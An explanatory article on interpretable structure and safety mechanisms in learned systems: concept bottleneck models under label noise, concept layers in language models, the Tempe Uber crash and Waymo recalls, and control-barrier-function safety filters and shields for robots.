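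The damage was concentrated in about 23 percent of the features. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the model was right 66 percent of the time on those features and 99 percent of the time on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five features that most influenced the answer were all in the worst-affected group.

Flipped labels may affect rare features most, and these are often the features that distinguish a species. If 5 percent of birds have a feature and 20 percent of its labels are flipped, about five in six of the "yes" labels are wrong.

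Park and colleagues tried a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. It raised accuracy from 50.4 to 54.2 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, but only from 4.0 to 5.0 percent with 40 percent flipped. They also recommend that users start by correcting the features the model is least certain about, since these tend to be the ones that bad labels have damaged.

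Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the loss instead. Their method draws a guess from the model's own probabilities and adjusts the weights only if the guess differs from the label, so a wrong label has less effect. To imitate human error, they flipped more labels where the original labeller was less confident. Accuracy on birds was 79.3 percent with the new loss and 73.3 percent with the usual one.

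The usual loss had given 75.3 percent accuracy without the added errors, so these more realistic mistakes lowered it by only 2 points. The feature predictions worsened more, with their average AUC falling from 0.937 to 0.876. Leakage may explain the difference. Penaloza and colleagues trained both stages jointly with correct species labels, so the model could learn to identify a bird even where its feature labels were wrong. If leakage is the cause, a developer who checks only the final accuracy could miss a serious problem with the feature labels.

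The original bird labels came from single volunteers or paid workers without expert knowledge, and Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every photograph of a crow. Voting removes random mistakes, but not a confusion that most labellers share. It also wouldn't work for knees, because patients with the same grade can have different findings.

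Giving every bird of a species the same labels also has a drawback, because the model can recognise the species by any means and infer the wing pattern from that. This might be why Margeloiu and colleagues found that the "wing pattern" score responded to the whole bird, even with independent training. They warn, however, that their method for locating the relevant pixels may be unreliable.

All these experiments tested the models against labels without the added mistakes. In practice, the test labels usually come from the same people as the training labels. If a radiologist consistently mistakes a shadow for a bone spur, the model will learn to do the same and still score well on the test, so catching the error takes a second, independent reader.

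### Concept layers in language models

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the high-scoring ones. Developers can put a layer of named concepts inside the model, before it computes these scores. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds one to a model that has already been trained. The method converts the model's internal state into concept scores, which people can change before it converts them back. In a model that assesses credit applications, for example, a developer could lower the score for "Politics" to reduce bias.

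Newer models have much larger layers of this kind. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 8.4 billion weights and 33,732 named medical concepts, according to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). Users can overwrite any concept score, as a clinician can overwrite a knee finding.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which each token's score is a sum of contributions from at most 160 concepts, so an auditor can see exactly how much each one added. But only 32 of the 160 come from the list of known concepts. The model learned the other 128 "unknown" concepts without labels, so they raise the same problem as the 500 unnamed numbers in the bird model.

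Controlling the model's output also takes extra work. The developers of this design found that switching a concept on strongly doesn't guarantee text about it, because the concept may also promote unrelated filler words. They added a training phase that switched on chosen concepts and taught the model to write about them. This improved all its scores on a test of how well people could steer it.

Steering a model towards a topic is easier than correcting its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* examined Steerling-8B and an ordinary model of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded that methods that intervene on a model's internals could not correct its errors, even when the internal representations were nearly perfect. The 33,732 concept scores for every word a model writes are also too many for anyone to check, unlike the ten findings a clinician can check against an X-ray.

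## Self-driving cars with maps and separate modules

The second stage of the knee model works only from ten named findings. Similarly, the planner in a traditional self-driving car receives a list of nearby objects, not the camera images. Engineers call this a modular design, and it usually has four parts.

1. Perception turns the readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a category, a position and a speed.
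2. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds.
3. Planning chooses a path that avoids the predicted positions and obeys traffic rules.
4. Control turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Many of these cars also use a high-definition map of lane markings, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, which the developer prepares before the car drives a route. The developer therefore builds in the object categories, the format of the list, the planner's rules and the map. Other parts are learned, since perception modules commonly use neural networks.

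An end-to-end design replaces the modules with one neural network that takes in sensor data and produces steering commands or a path. Developers train it on recordings of driving, and each correction adjusts the whole network, including the first layers that process the images. They don't have to define what counts as a pedestrian or choose which information about pedestrians to pass to a planner.

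In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) compares the two designs from the viewpoint of General Motors, which builds a mixture of both. Modular systems need less data and let engineers test each part separately, but they adapt poorly to new places and rare situations. End-to-end systems keep improving with more driving data, but they are hard to inspect and have no separate parts to test.

### The Tempe crash

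On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with a modular driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the crash. The details below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

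The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The category determined which goal the system assumed the object had. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It assumed no goal for objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assumed no set goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians while it measured their movement.

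The system also used an object's past positions to predict where it would go, but discarded them whenever the object's category changed. Suppose someone crossing a road is 0, 1.5 and then 3 metres from the kerb, at one-second intervals. From those positions, the system could predict that the person will be 4.5 metres from the kerb a second later. If a change of category erases the first two positions, only the 3-metre one remains, and the system can't work out speed or direction from a single position.

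The woman's category changed repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
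| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

Another built-in rule then delayed the braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the system waited one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the system gave no warning when the delay began.

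After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. Hard braking no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow an estimate of how much the delay mattered. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, increasing the braking at the permitted rate, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the permitted rate from 5 to 20, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph. The delay therefore made little difference by itself, because another built-in limit would have kept the braking weak anyway.

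The earlier failure to predict her path mattered more. Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before that moment, and avoided her. The simulation doesn't show which change prevented the collision, because the new version included several.

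The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 of them, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

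Uber could easily have foreseen this gap in its software's rules. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they occasionally encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk. Their training also covered such crossings.

The modular design did make the crash easier to investigate. Each module recorded its output as categories and paths that people could read, so investigators could tell a failure to detect the woman from a failure to predict her movement. An end-to-end car might have recorded only images and steering commands, and the many values its network computed in between would have had no names. Engineers could rerun such a network on altered images to look for the cause, but they would have to guess what to alter. The explanation of the Tempe crash was still incomplete, because the logs don't show why the perception module kept changing how it classified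 the woman.

### The case for end-to-end driving

Developers of end-to-end systems don't want to depend on people to list every category and goal in advance. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued for this approach in an October 2025 post. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him on how training works: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the corrections that training calculates for each weight. In an end-to-end network, they adjust the early layers to pass on whatever improves the driving.

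Elluswamy gives the example of judging whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put. An object list might contain only "animal, stationary" and the animal's position, leaving out the posture a human driver would notice. He also argues that many driving decisions, such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, involve values that are hard to write down. Tesla's network learns these values from human driving. But people also speed and roll through stop signs, so developers still have to choose which driving to copy.

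Alex Kendall, chief executive of the London company Wayve, argues that a car must cope with situations nobody has anticipated, because every drive includes something new. He was speaking in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Wayve uses no high-definition maps, and Kendall says its car was ready for journalists to try in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there. That is good evidence that the system adapts quickly, but a demonstration is too short to measure how often it makes rare, serious mistakes.

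Kendall also rejects the idea that a complex system should be interpretable enough to trace an outcome to "a single line of code". The Tempe crash is a partial counterexample, because investigators identified particular rules that contributed to it. Kendall is sceptical of adding hard constraints to a learned system and says such hybrids often get "the worst of both worlds".

Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict. In the same July 2026 article, Shirouzu reports that Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van but is still trying to get comfortable with the system's approach to safety. Nissan's technology chief called Wayve's the "most advanced" system but found it difficult to see how it makes decisions.

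Unusual situations are a problem for both approaches, because people may not have written a rule for them and training may not have included enough examples. Kendall accepts that developers can't just add data and "hope that hallucinations go away". Wayve's system identifies safe paths as well as choosing how to drive, so it also has some structure that people can inspect.

### Waymo's mixed design

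Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, offers paid driverless rides in about a dozen US cities. It has moved towards end-to-end training but kept some of the modular structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the design.

One part of Waymo's model combines camera, lidar and radar data. It produces an explicit list of objects, as well as embeddings, which are sets of numbers learned in training that have no human-assigned names. A second part, a vision-language model, relates images to text and handles unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this part can signal that the car should take another route even if the lane is physically clear. A third part uses both sets of outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a trajectory for the car. Training can adjust all three parts together.

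The embeddings resemble the 500 unnamed numbers that Espinosa Zarlenga added to 22 named bird features. The embeddings let the model use details that the object list omits, so the list can't fully explain the path. The car may drive differently in two scenes that have the same object list.

Waymo therefore adds a separate validation layer that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says this layer compares plans with physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop".

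Suppose the model proposes to continue at 20 metres per second for another half second, and a stopped truck is 35 metres ahead. The car would then be 25 metres from the truck, but braking to a stop at 7 metres per second squared would take 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres. A simple physical check would therefore reject the plan. The check would accept the same plan if the perception system missed the truck.

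The protection is thus a conditional guarantee at best. Its strength is also hard to judge, because Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning. Some robot filters come with a mathematical proof that they enforce their rule, but Waymo gives no such proof for this layer in either of its posts.

Waymo treats its maps as a "prior", meaning information that the system starts with and combines with what the sensors detect. The map is closer to a soft constraint, because a temporary stop sign can override it. Waymo has also replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, so that the models can learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". Waymo agrees with Tesla and Wayve on that point, but disagrees with them about whether to keep the map, the named objects and the final check.

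### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then recalled the software and map on all 672 of its driverless cars. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a car could hit a pole only if four conditions were met at the same time.

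- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The report doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how bad it would be to hit an object. A plastic bag should score low and a pole high. The system must have detected the pole to score it, so the problem was in how it judged the pole.

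The map was missing a road edge, and the perception system gave the pole a low damage score. Either the road edge or a high damage score would have been enough to keep the car from hitting the pole.

Two protections are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the map lacks an edge at 1 pole in 100, and perception misjudges 1 pole in 1,000. If these errors are unrelated, both occur at 1 pole in 100,000. But if both tend to happen in alleys where poles stand in the paving with no kerb, they will coincide more often. Waymo's report doesn't give the rate at which they coincided.

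Like most of Reactome's errors, the map's error was an omission, but this one allowed the car to drive where it shouldn't.

Waymo repaired both protections. It updated the software in every car between 29 May and 3 June, and all of them were using a corrected map by 6 June. The map repair is precise, but it only helps where mappers know about a pole. The software repair can also help at poles that mappers missed or that someone installed later.

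### A school bus rule that misfired

Drivers in the United States normally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.

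The feature already existed, but Waymo's August 2025 software changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The amiodarone alert failed in a similar way, because the information it relied on changed while its rule stayed the same.

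Engineers couldn't have found the fault by reading the feature's rule, since it is sensible to avoid blocking a bus. They needed to test the rule together with the new predictions. They also needed to decide which of two rules should take priority when they conflict. Waymo's repair gave priority to staying still for the bus, even if the car seems to be blocking someone.

The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions resulting from the fault. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and all the cars had the new software by 17 November.

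The repair may not have been enough. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete. Either the repair was faulty or the cars also pass school buses for other reasons. Engineers can easily propose a repair when the system has a named rule, but they can find out whether it was the right repair only by testing it on the road.

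### Closed freeways and flooded roads

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

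Those two faults need different repairs. If the system recognises the zone but ranks another hazard as more important, engineers can change the ranking. If it doesn't recognise the zone, a later check for closed lanes may lack the information it needs, which is probably why a validation layer can't be relied on to prevent such incidents, although the report doesn't mention that layer.

The Phoenix closures had been planned in advance, so a map could have included them and kept the cars out even when perception missed the signs. Waymo's remedy covered 3,871 cars and included software changes and better ways of identifying planned construction zones.

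Waymo returned to freeways in late June, but the problem continued. In November, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after three drove into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of which concerned closed freeway lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

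Maps were more useful after a car drove into floodwater in April 2026. The empty car, on a road with a 40 mph limit, had detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather limits the same day to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This temporary measure covered 3,791 cars while engineers worked on a permanent repair.

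Here the map acted as a hard constraint that could keep every car off a listed road immediately, without retraining. But it protects cars only on roads and in weather that Waymo has identified as risky, and a restriction that is too broad also keeps them off those roads when they are dry.

These reports also show that outsiders may learn little about a failure even when the system has named parts. All five of the Waymo recall reports discussed in this section leave the field for the cause of the defect empty or mark it "not reported", although most of them describe the fault elsewhere. The least informative, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), attributes 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how the cars detected the barriers or how they responded. Waymo's logs may well show whether perception or planning failed in each case, but a reader of the report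 can't tell. In Tempe, investigators could tell because Uber gave them the logs.

### What the crash figures can show

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered roughly 50 million driverless miles. The result may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Waymo itself reports a 95 percent reduction, but only for serious crashes.

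These figures show that a car with a mixed design can be much safer than a human driver, but not how much of the improvement comes from the map, the object list or the validation layer. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, and the company chooses where and in what weather they drive.

Tesla says drivers using its system have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, argues that Tesla's method undercounts crashes. Tesla's figure is also for a system supervised by a person, so it doesn't measure how safe the network would be alone. Wayve's first London rides through Uber, which began in September 2026, also have a trained driver on board, IoT Insider reports.

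The mix of roads can change a crash rate even if the driving system stays the same. According to Motorhead, the share of Tesla's miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. If there were 3 crashes per million miles off highways and 1 on them, that shift alone would raise the overall rate from 1.72 to 1.84, or about 7 percent. Comparing Tesla with Waymo is harder still, because the companies also differ in their sensors, cities and use of human supervision.

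A controlled comparison would use the same cars, sensors, training data and roads, and remove one piece of built-in structure at a time, similar to scrambling P-NET's pathways. The published crash figures don't come from such a test. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

Waymo says it has tried the end-to-end approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's "safety bar" at its scale. Waymo is in a good position to know, but it benefits commercially if regulators and customers expect the maps and checks it already has. The interview gives no figures from those trials, so outsiders can't judge how far short the end-to-end systems fell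 or whether newer ones would do better.

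## A safety filter around a learned robot arm

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge in the basket". It outputs a series of small movements of the robot's hand and commands to open or close the gripper. Developers usually train it on recordings of people steering a robot arm through tasks. If the recordings contain few obstacles, the arm may complete its task but knock over a glass on the way.

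To prevent this, developers can add a safety filter to an existing VLA without retraining it. Like Waymo's validation layer, the filter checks the model's proposed movements. It replaces a forbidden movement with the nearest one its rule allows.

### How a control barrier function works

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, in a form described by Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Designers choose a function h of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an arm near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. The filter enforces the rule

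dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designers choose. When the arm is far from the obstacle, h is large and may shrink quickly. At the limit h is zero, so it may not shrink at all.

To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the rule keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, h(0), which means that

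h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

If h starts out positive, it stays positive.

The filter can influence h only through the movement command, u. The usual robot model is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes without a command and g describes the effect of the command. The rule then becomes

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

where ∇h(x) lists how fast h changes with each part of the state. Among the commands that satisfy this inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the VLA's own command by minimising ‖u − u_VLA‖². Because the inequality is linear in u, a computer can solve this problem in a few milliseconds.

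### A hand approaching a cup

Suppose a hand moves in a straight line towards a cup, and h is the gap between them in centimetres. The command u is the hand's speed towards the cup, so dh/dt = −u and the rule becomes u ≤ αh. If α is 2 per second, the speed limit in centimetres per second is twice the gap. The VLA's proposed speed is 40 cm/s throughout.

If the camera measures the cup as 3 cm farther away than it is, the filter calculates the limit from a gap that is 3 cm too large.

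| True gap | Speed if the position is right | Speed if the position is 3 cm off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 40 cm/s | 40 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 20 cm/s | 26 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 10 cm/s | 16 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 2 cm/s | 8 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 0 cm/s | 6 cm/s |

The hand hits the cup at 6 cm/s, even though the filter satisfies its inequality at every step. A 5 cm safety margin would prevent this collision, but when the camera is accurate, it would also keep the hand from reaching anything within 5 cm of the cup.

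Movement causes a similar problem. If the cup moves towards the hand at 5 cm/s, the correct limit is 2h − 5. That is negative when the gap is less than 2.5 cm, so the hand has to back away. A filter that treats the cup as stationary would let the hand keep moving forward.

The theory accounts for such errors. *Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 overview, says that noise and modelling errors might force a system out of its safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system still stays within a somewhat larger set. For example, if the hand always moves 1 cm/s faster than commanded, it overruns the limit by at most 1/α cm, or half a centimetre. Designers who know the largest possible disturbance can add a margin large enough to cover the overrun.

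### Testing a filter around moving hazards

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a filter on a simulated arm controlled by the VLA π0.5. At the start of each episode, a vision-language model names the hazard, which is the object the arm should avoid. A detector finds the hazard in the camera images, and the software fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the arm's gripper, wrist and forearm, and the filter applies the barrier rule to each of them. If the hazard moves, the software tracks it on camera and shifts its ellipsoid without changing the shape.

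The hazard stayed still in one test condition and moved at 5 cm/s in five others, for example in a small circle or back and forth. Each condition had 624 episodes. An episode counted as a collision if the hazard was ever more than 1 mm from where it should have been. Safe success means the arm completed its task without a collision.

| | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
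| No filter | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

The small drop in task success was not statistically significant, but the study couldn't rule out a change of three percentage points or more. The share of episodes in which the arm completed its task but had a collision fell from 33.6 to 11.0 percent, while the share in which it avoided the hazard but failed at its task rose from 5.0 to 22.3 percent.

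AEGIS protects only the robot's hand and doesn't update the hazard's position. It had significantly more collisions than the new filter, but the difference in safe success was not significant. OSCBF covers the arm with spheres that don't reach the open fingertips. When Agarwal replaced the ellipsoid representing the hazard with a larger sphere, OSCBF did about as well as the new filter in the one condition tested. Its poor overall result may therefore come from the shapes it used rather than its method of control.

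The 1 mm threshold also counts episodes in which the arm pushed something else into the hazard. The robot itself touched the hazard in 53.85 percent of episodes without a filter and in 13.17 percent with the new filter.

On a small physical arm, the filter reduced contacts from 11 in 16 episodes to 3 in 16. The arm completed 11 of its 16 tasks with the filter and 13 without it. Sixteen episodes per condition are too few to give reliable rates, but the results agree with the simulation.

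### Why a filter with a theorem still collides

The theorem requires a stationary hazard, exact knowledge of the hazard and the robot, a safe starting position, continuous control and at least one allowed movement at every moment. Agarwal acknowledges that the working system does not meet these conditions and presents the lower collision rate as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

The study gave the filter progressively better information about a hazard that moved 30 cm and stopped, to measure how much inaccurate perception mattered.

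| What the filter had to work with | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Hazard's position at the start only | 30.29% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.44% |
| Shape from the detector, true movement | 20.19% |
| Exact shape, true movement | 18.43% |

Perfect information about the hazard removed only 4 of the 22 percentage points, so the remaining collisions must have other causes. For example, the filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the forearm moves when the hand moves.

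Large position errors still reduce the filter's benefit. In a test with stationary hazards, the filter kept 92 percent of its benefit when the hazard's ellipsoid was shifted by 2.5 cm, and 73 percent when it was shifted by 5 cm. It kept only 28 percent when the hazard moved 5 cm and the ellipsoid stayed in place.

The collision rate was about the same whether the tracker measured the hazard's position 20 times a second or once a second, because the measured position was off by about 5 cm either way.

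How the filter models the robot's shape matters more than these tracking errors. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared filters that protect different parts of a simulated arm. A run counted as safe if no object unrelated to the task moved more than 1 cm. The share of safe runs was 68 percent when the filter protected the hand and whatever it was holding, 78 percent when it protected the whole arm but not the held object, and 97 percent when it protected the whole arm and the held object. These figures aren't comparable with Agarwal's, partly because the threshold for movement was ten times as large. The filter also got information from the simulator about which objects the arm was supposed to touch.

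Zhen and colleagues' proof does not cover the moment of grasping. When the gripper closes on a cup, the filter must protect the cup as well as the arm, and the cup may already be too close to something else. The proof applies again only if the arm and cup are in a safe position once the grasp is complete.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, also protected the whole arm and the held object, raising the share of simulated runs without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras never see, held objects slipping in the gripper, and the simulator sometimes registering contact before the visible surfaces meet, which throws the arm off course. The third cause is specific to simulation, but the other two would also affect a real robot.

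Sometimes no movement satisfies the rule. An arm reaching between two bottles may be unable to keep its distance from both, or an obstacle may approach faster than the arm can retreat. Agarwal's filter then lets the VLA's original command through, so it gives no protection in these cases. Zhen and colleagues' filter can break the rule, but its optimisation heavily penalises doing so. Another option is an emergency stop, although a moving obstacle can still hit a stopped arm.

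### Keeping the robot useful

A filter can also push the arm into positions that the VLA never encountered in training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real arm with an obstacle blocking the direct path. Without a filter, π0.5 put a sponge into a basket in 30 percent of runs but hit the obstacle in every run. With a filter, it never hit the obstacle, but its success rate fell to 5 percent.

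They then retrained the model on the same number of demonstrations, but had people complete the task along more varied paths. Success with the filter rose to 65 percent, or 75 percent if the demonstrations included steering around obstacles. Similarly, the hard constraint on Min and Azizan's simulated robot reduced performance only slightly when training took it into account.

Varied training couldn't replace the filter. Without the filter, the retrained models hit the obstacle in 20 to 35 percent of runs, and in 50 to 65 percent when the obstacles differed from those in training. In the main experiment, none of the 240 runs with the filter ended in a collision. This is strong evidence that a filter works well when there is one obstacle and the cameras can see it clearly.

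### Where the obstacle comes from

The barrier rule is easy to inspect, but it depends on how the filter locates obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues use a map of occupied space, built from camera and laser scanner data. Anything in the map counts as an obstacle unless the task requires the robot to touch it. An auditor can check the map against distances measured with a tape measure.

AEGIS, introduced in *VLSA* (2025), has a vision-language model pick out the most critical obstacle. People can read the name it chooses and check whether the ellipsoid is in the right place. But the model is a large neural network, and nothing guarantees that its choice is right. In Agarwal's tests, which used the same approach, the model's description led the filter to guard the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes. This error was not visible in the average collision rate. Naming and locating the hazard also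 took about 1.6 seconds, too long to repeat for every movement.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get this information from the VLA itself. A VLA contains many attention heads, components that calculate how much weight to give each part of the input. The team ran four episodes and chose the head that focused most strongly on the object the robot was supposed to approach. Their filter treats the object this head focuses on as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

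Reading the attention head takes less than a millisecond, so the filter can update its target at every step. With moving obstacles, it reduced collisions to an average of 27 percent, compared with 71 percent for a filter that located the obstacle only at the start. It often did worse than that simpler filter when obstacles were stationary, especially on long tasks.

The drawback is that the filter now depends on the model it is supposed to check. If the VLA mistakenly reaches for a wine glass instead of a plate, the attention head will probably indicate the glass, and the filter will stop protecting the glass. After each retraining, an auditor would also have to confirm that the chosen head still tracks the target.

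A third approach replaces the measured distance with a learned safety score, computed from a network's internal numerical representation of the scene (its latent space). This could cover dangers that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling a drink. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a network to estimate whether a movement would eventually break a written rule, such as "avoid the milk box". When the score is too low, the filter looks for a similar movement with a higher score.

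In a grasping task, this filter lowered collisions from 76 to 46 percent, but task success fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84 to 72 percent. The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. In another grasping test, the arm touched the named object 26 percent of the time and an unnamed one 74 percent of the time. When the objects were new to the filter, the arm touched the named one 52 percent of the time.

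Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee compliance. They used measured distances to train it because vision-language models were poor at recognising failure. The best of the eleven they tested recognised only 56.4 percent of violations.

A learned score is also the hardest of these sources to check. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same internal representation, in which case the filter must treat them alike. Some of these filters learn from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that errors in those predictions can carry over into the safety score. It proposes tracking how wrong recent predictions were and using the lowest safety score within that range of error. This makes the filter more cautious when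 predictions are poor, but it can't reveal a danger that the representation leaves out.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a safety filter that works on separate choices instead of continuous movements is usually called a shield. It needs a model of the world that lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each result. A classical shield uses the model to find every action that could eventually lead to a bad state, blocks those actions and substitutes an allowed one. If the model is right, the system never reaches a bad state.

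The model may include written assumptions, which can be false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The shield's designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

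Their system detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and rewrites the rules in a form people can read. It weakens the assumption first, and if no controller can then meet all the requirements, it weakens a requirement too. In the mine, it would have to relax either the flooding rule or the methane rule. Someone should review that choice, because the repaired rules can be consistent and still permit an explosion.

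Another problem with classical shields is that they block any action with even a tiny chance of leading to harm, which may leave an agent with almost no actions it can take. Some newer shields block only actions that raise the risk by more than a set amount, but small risks add up. An agent that takes a 1 percent risk a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

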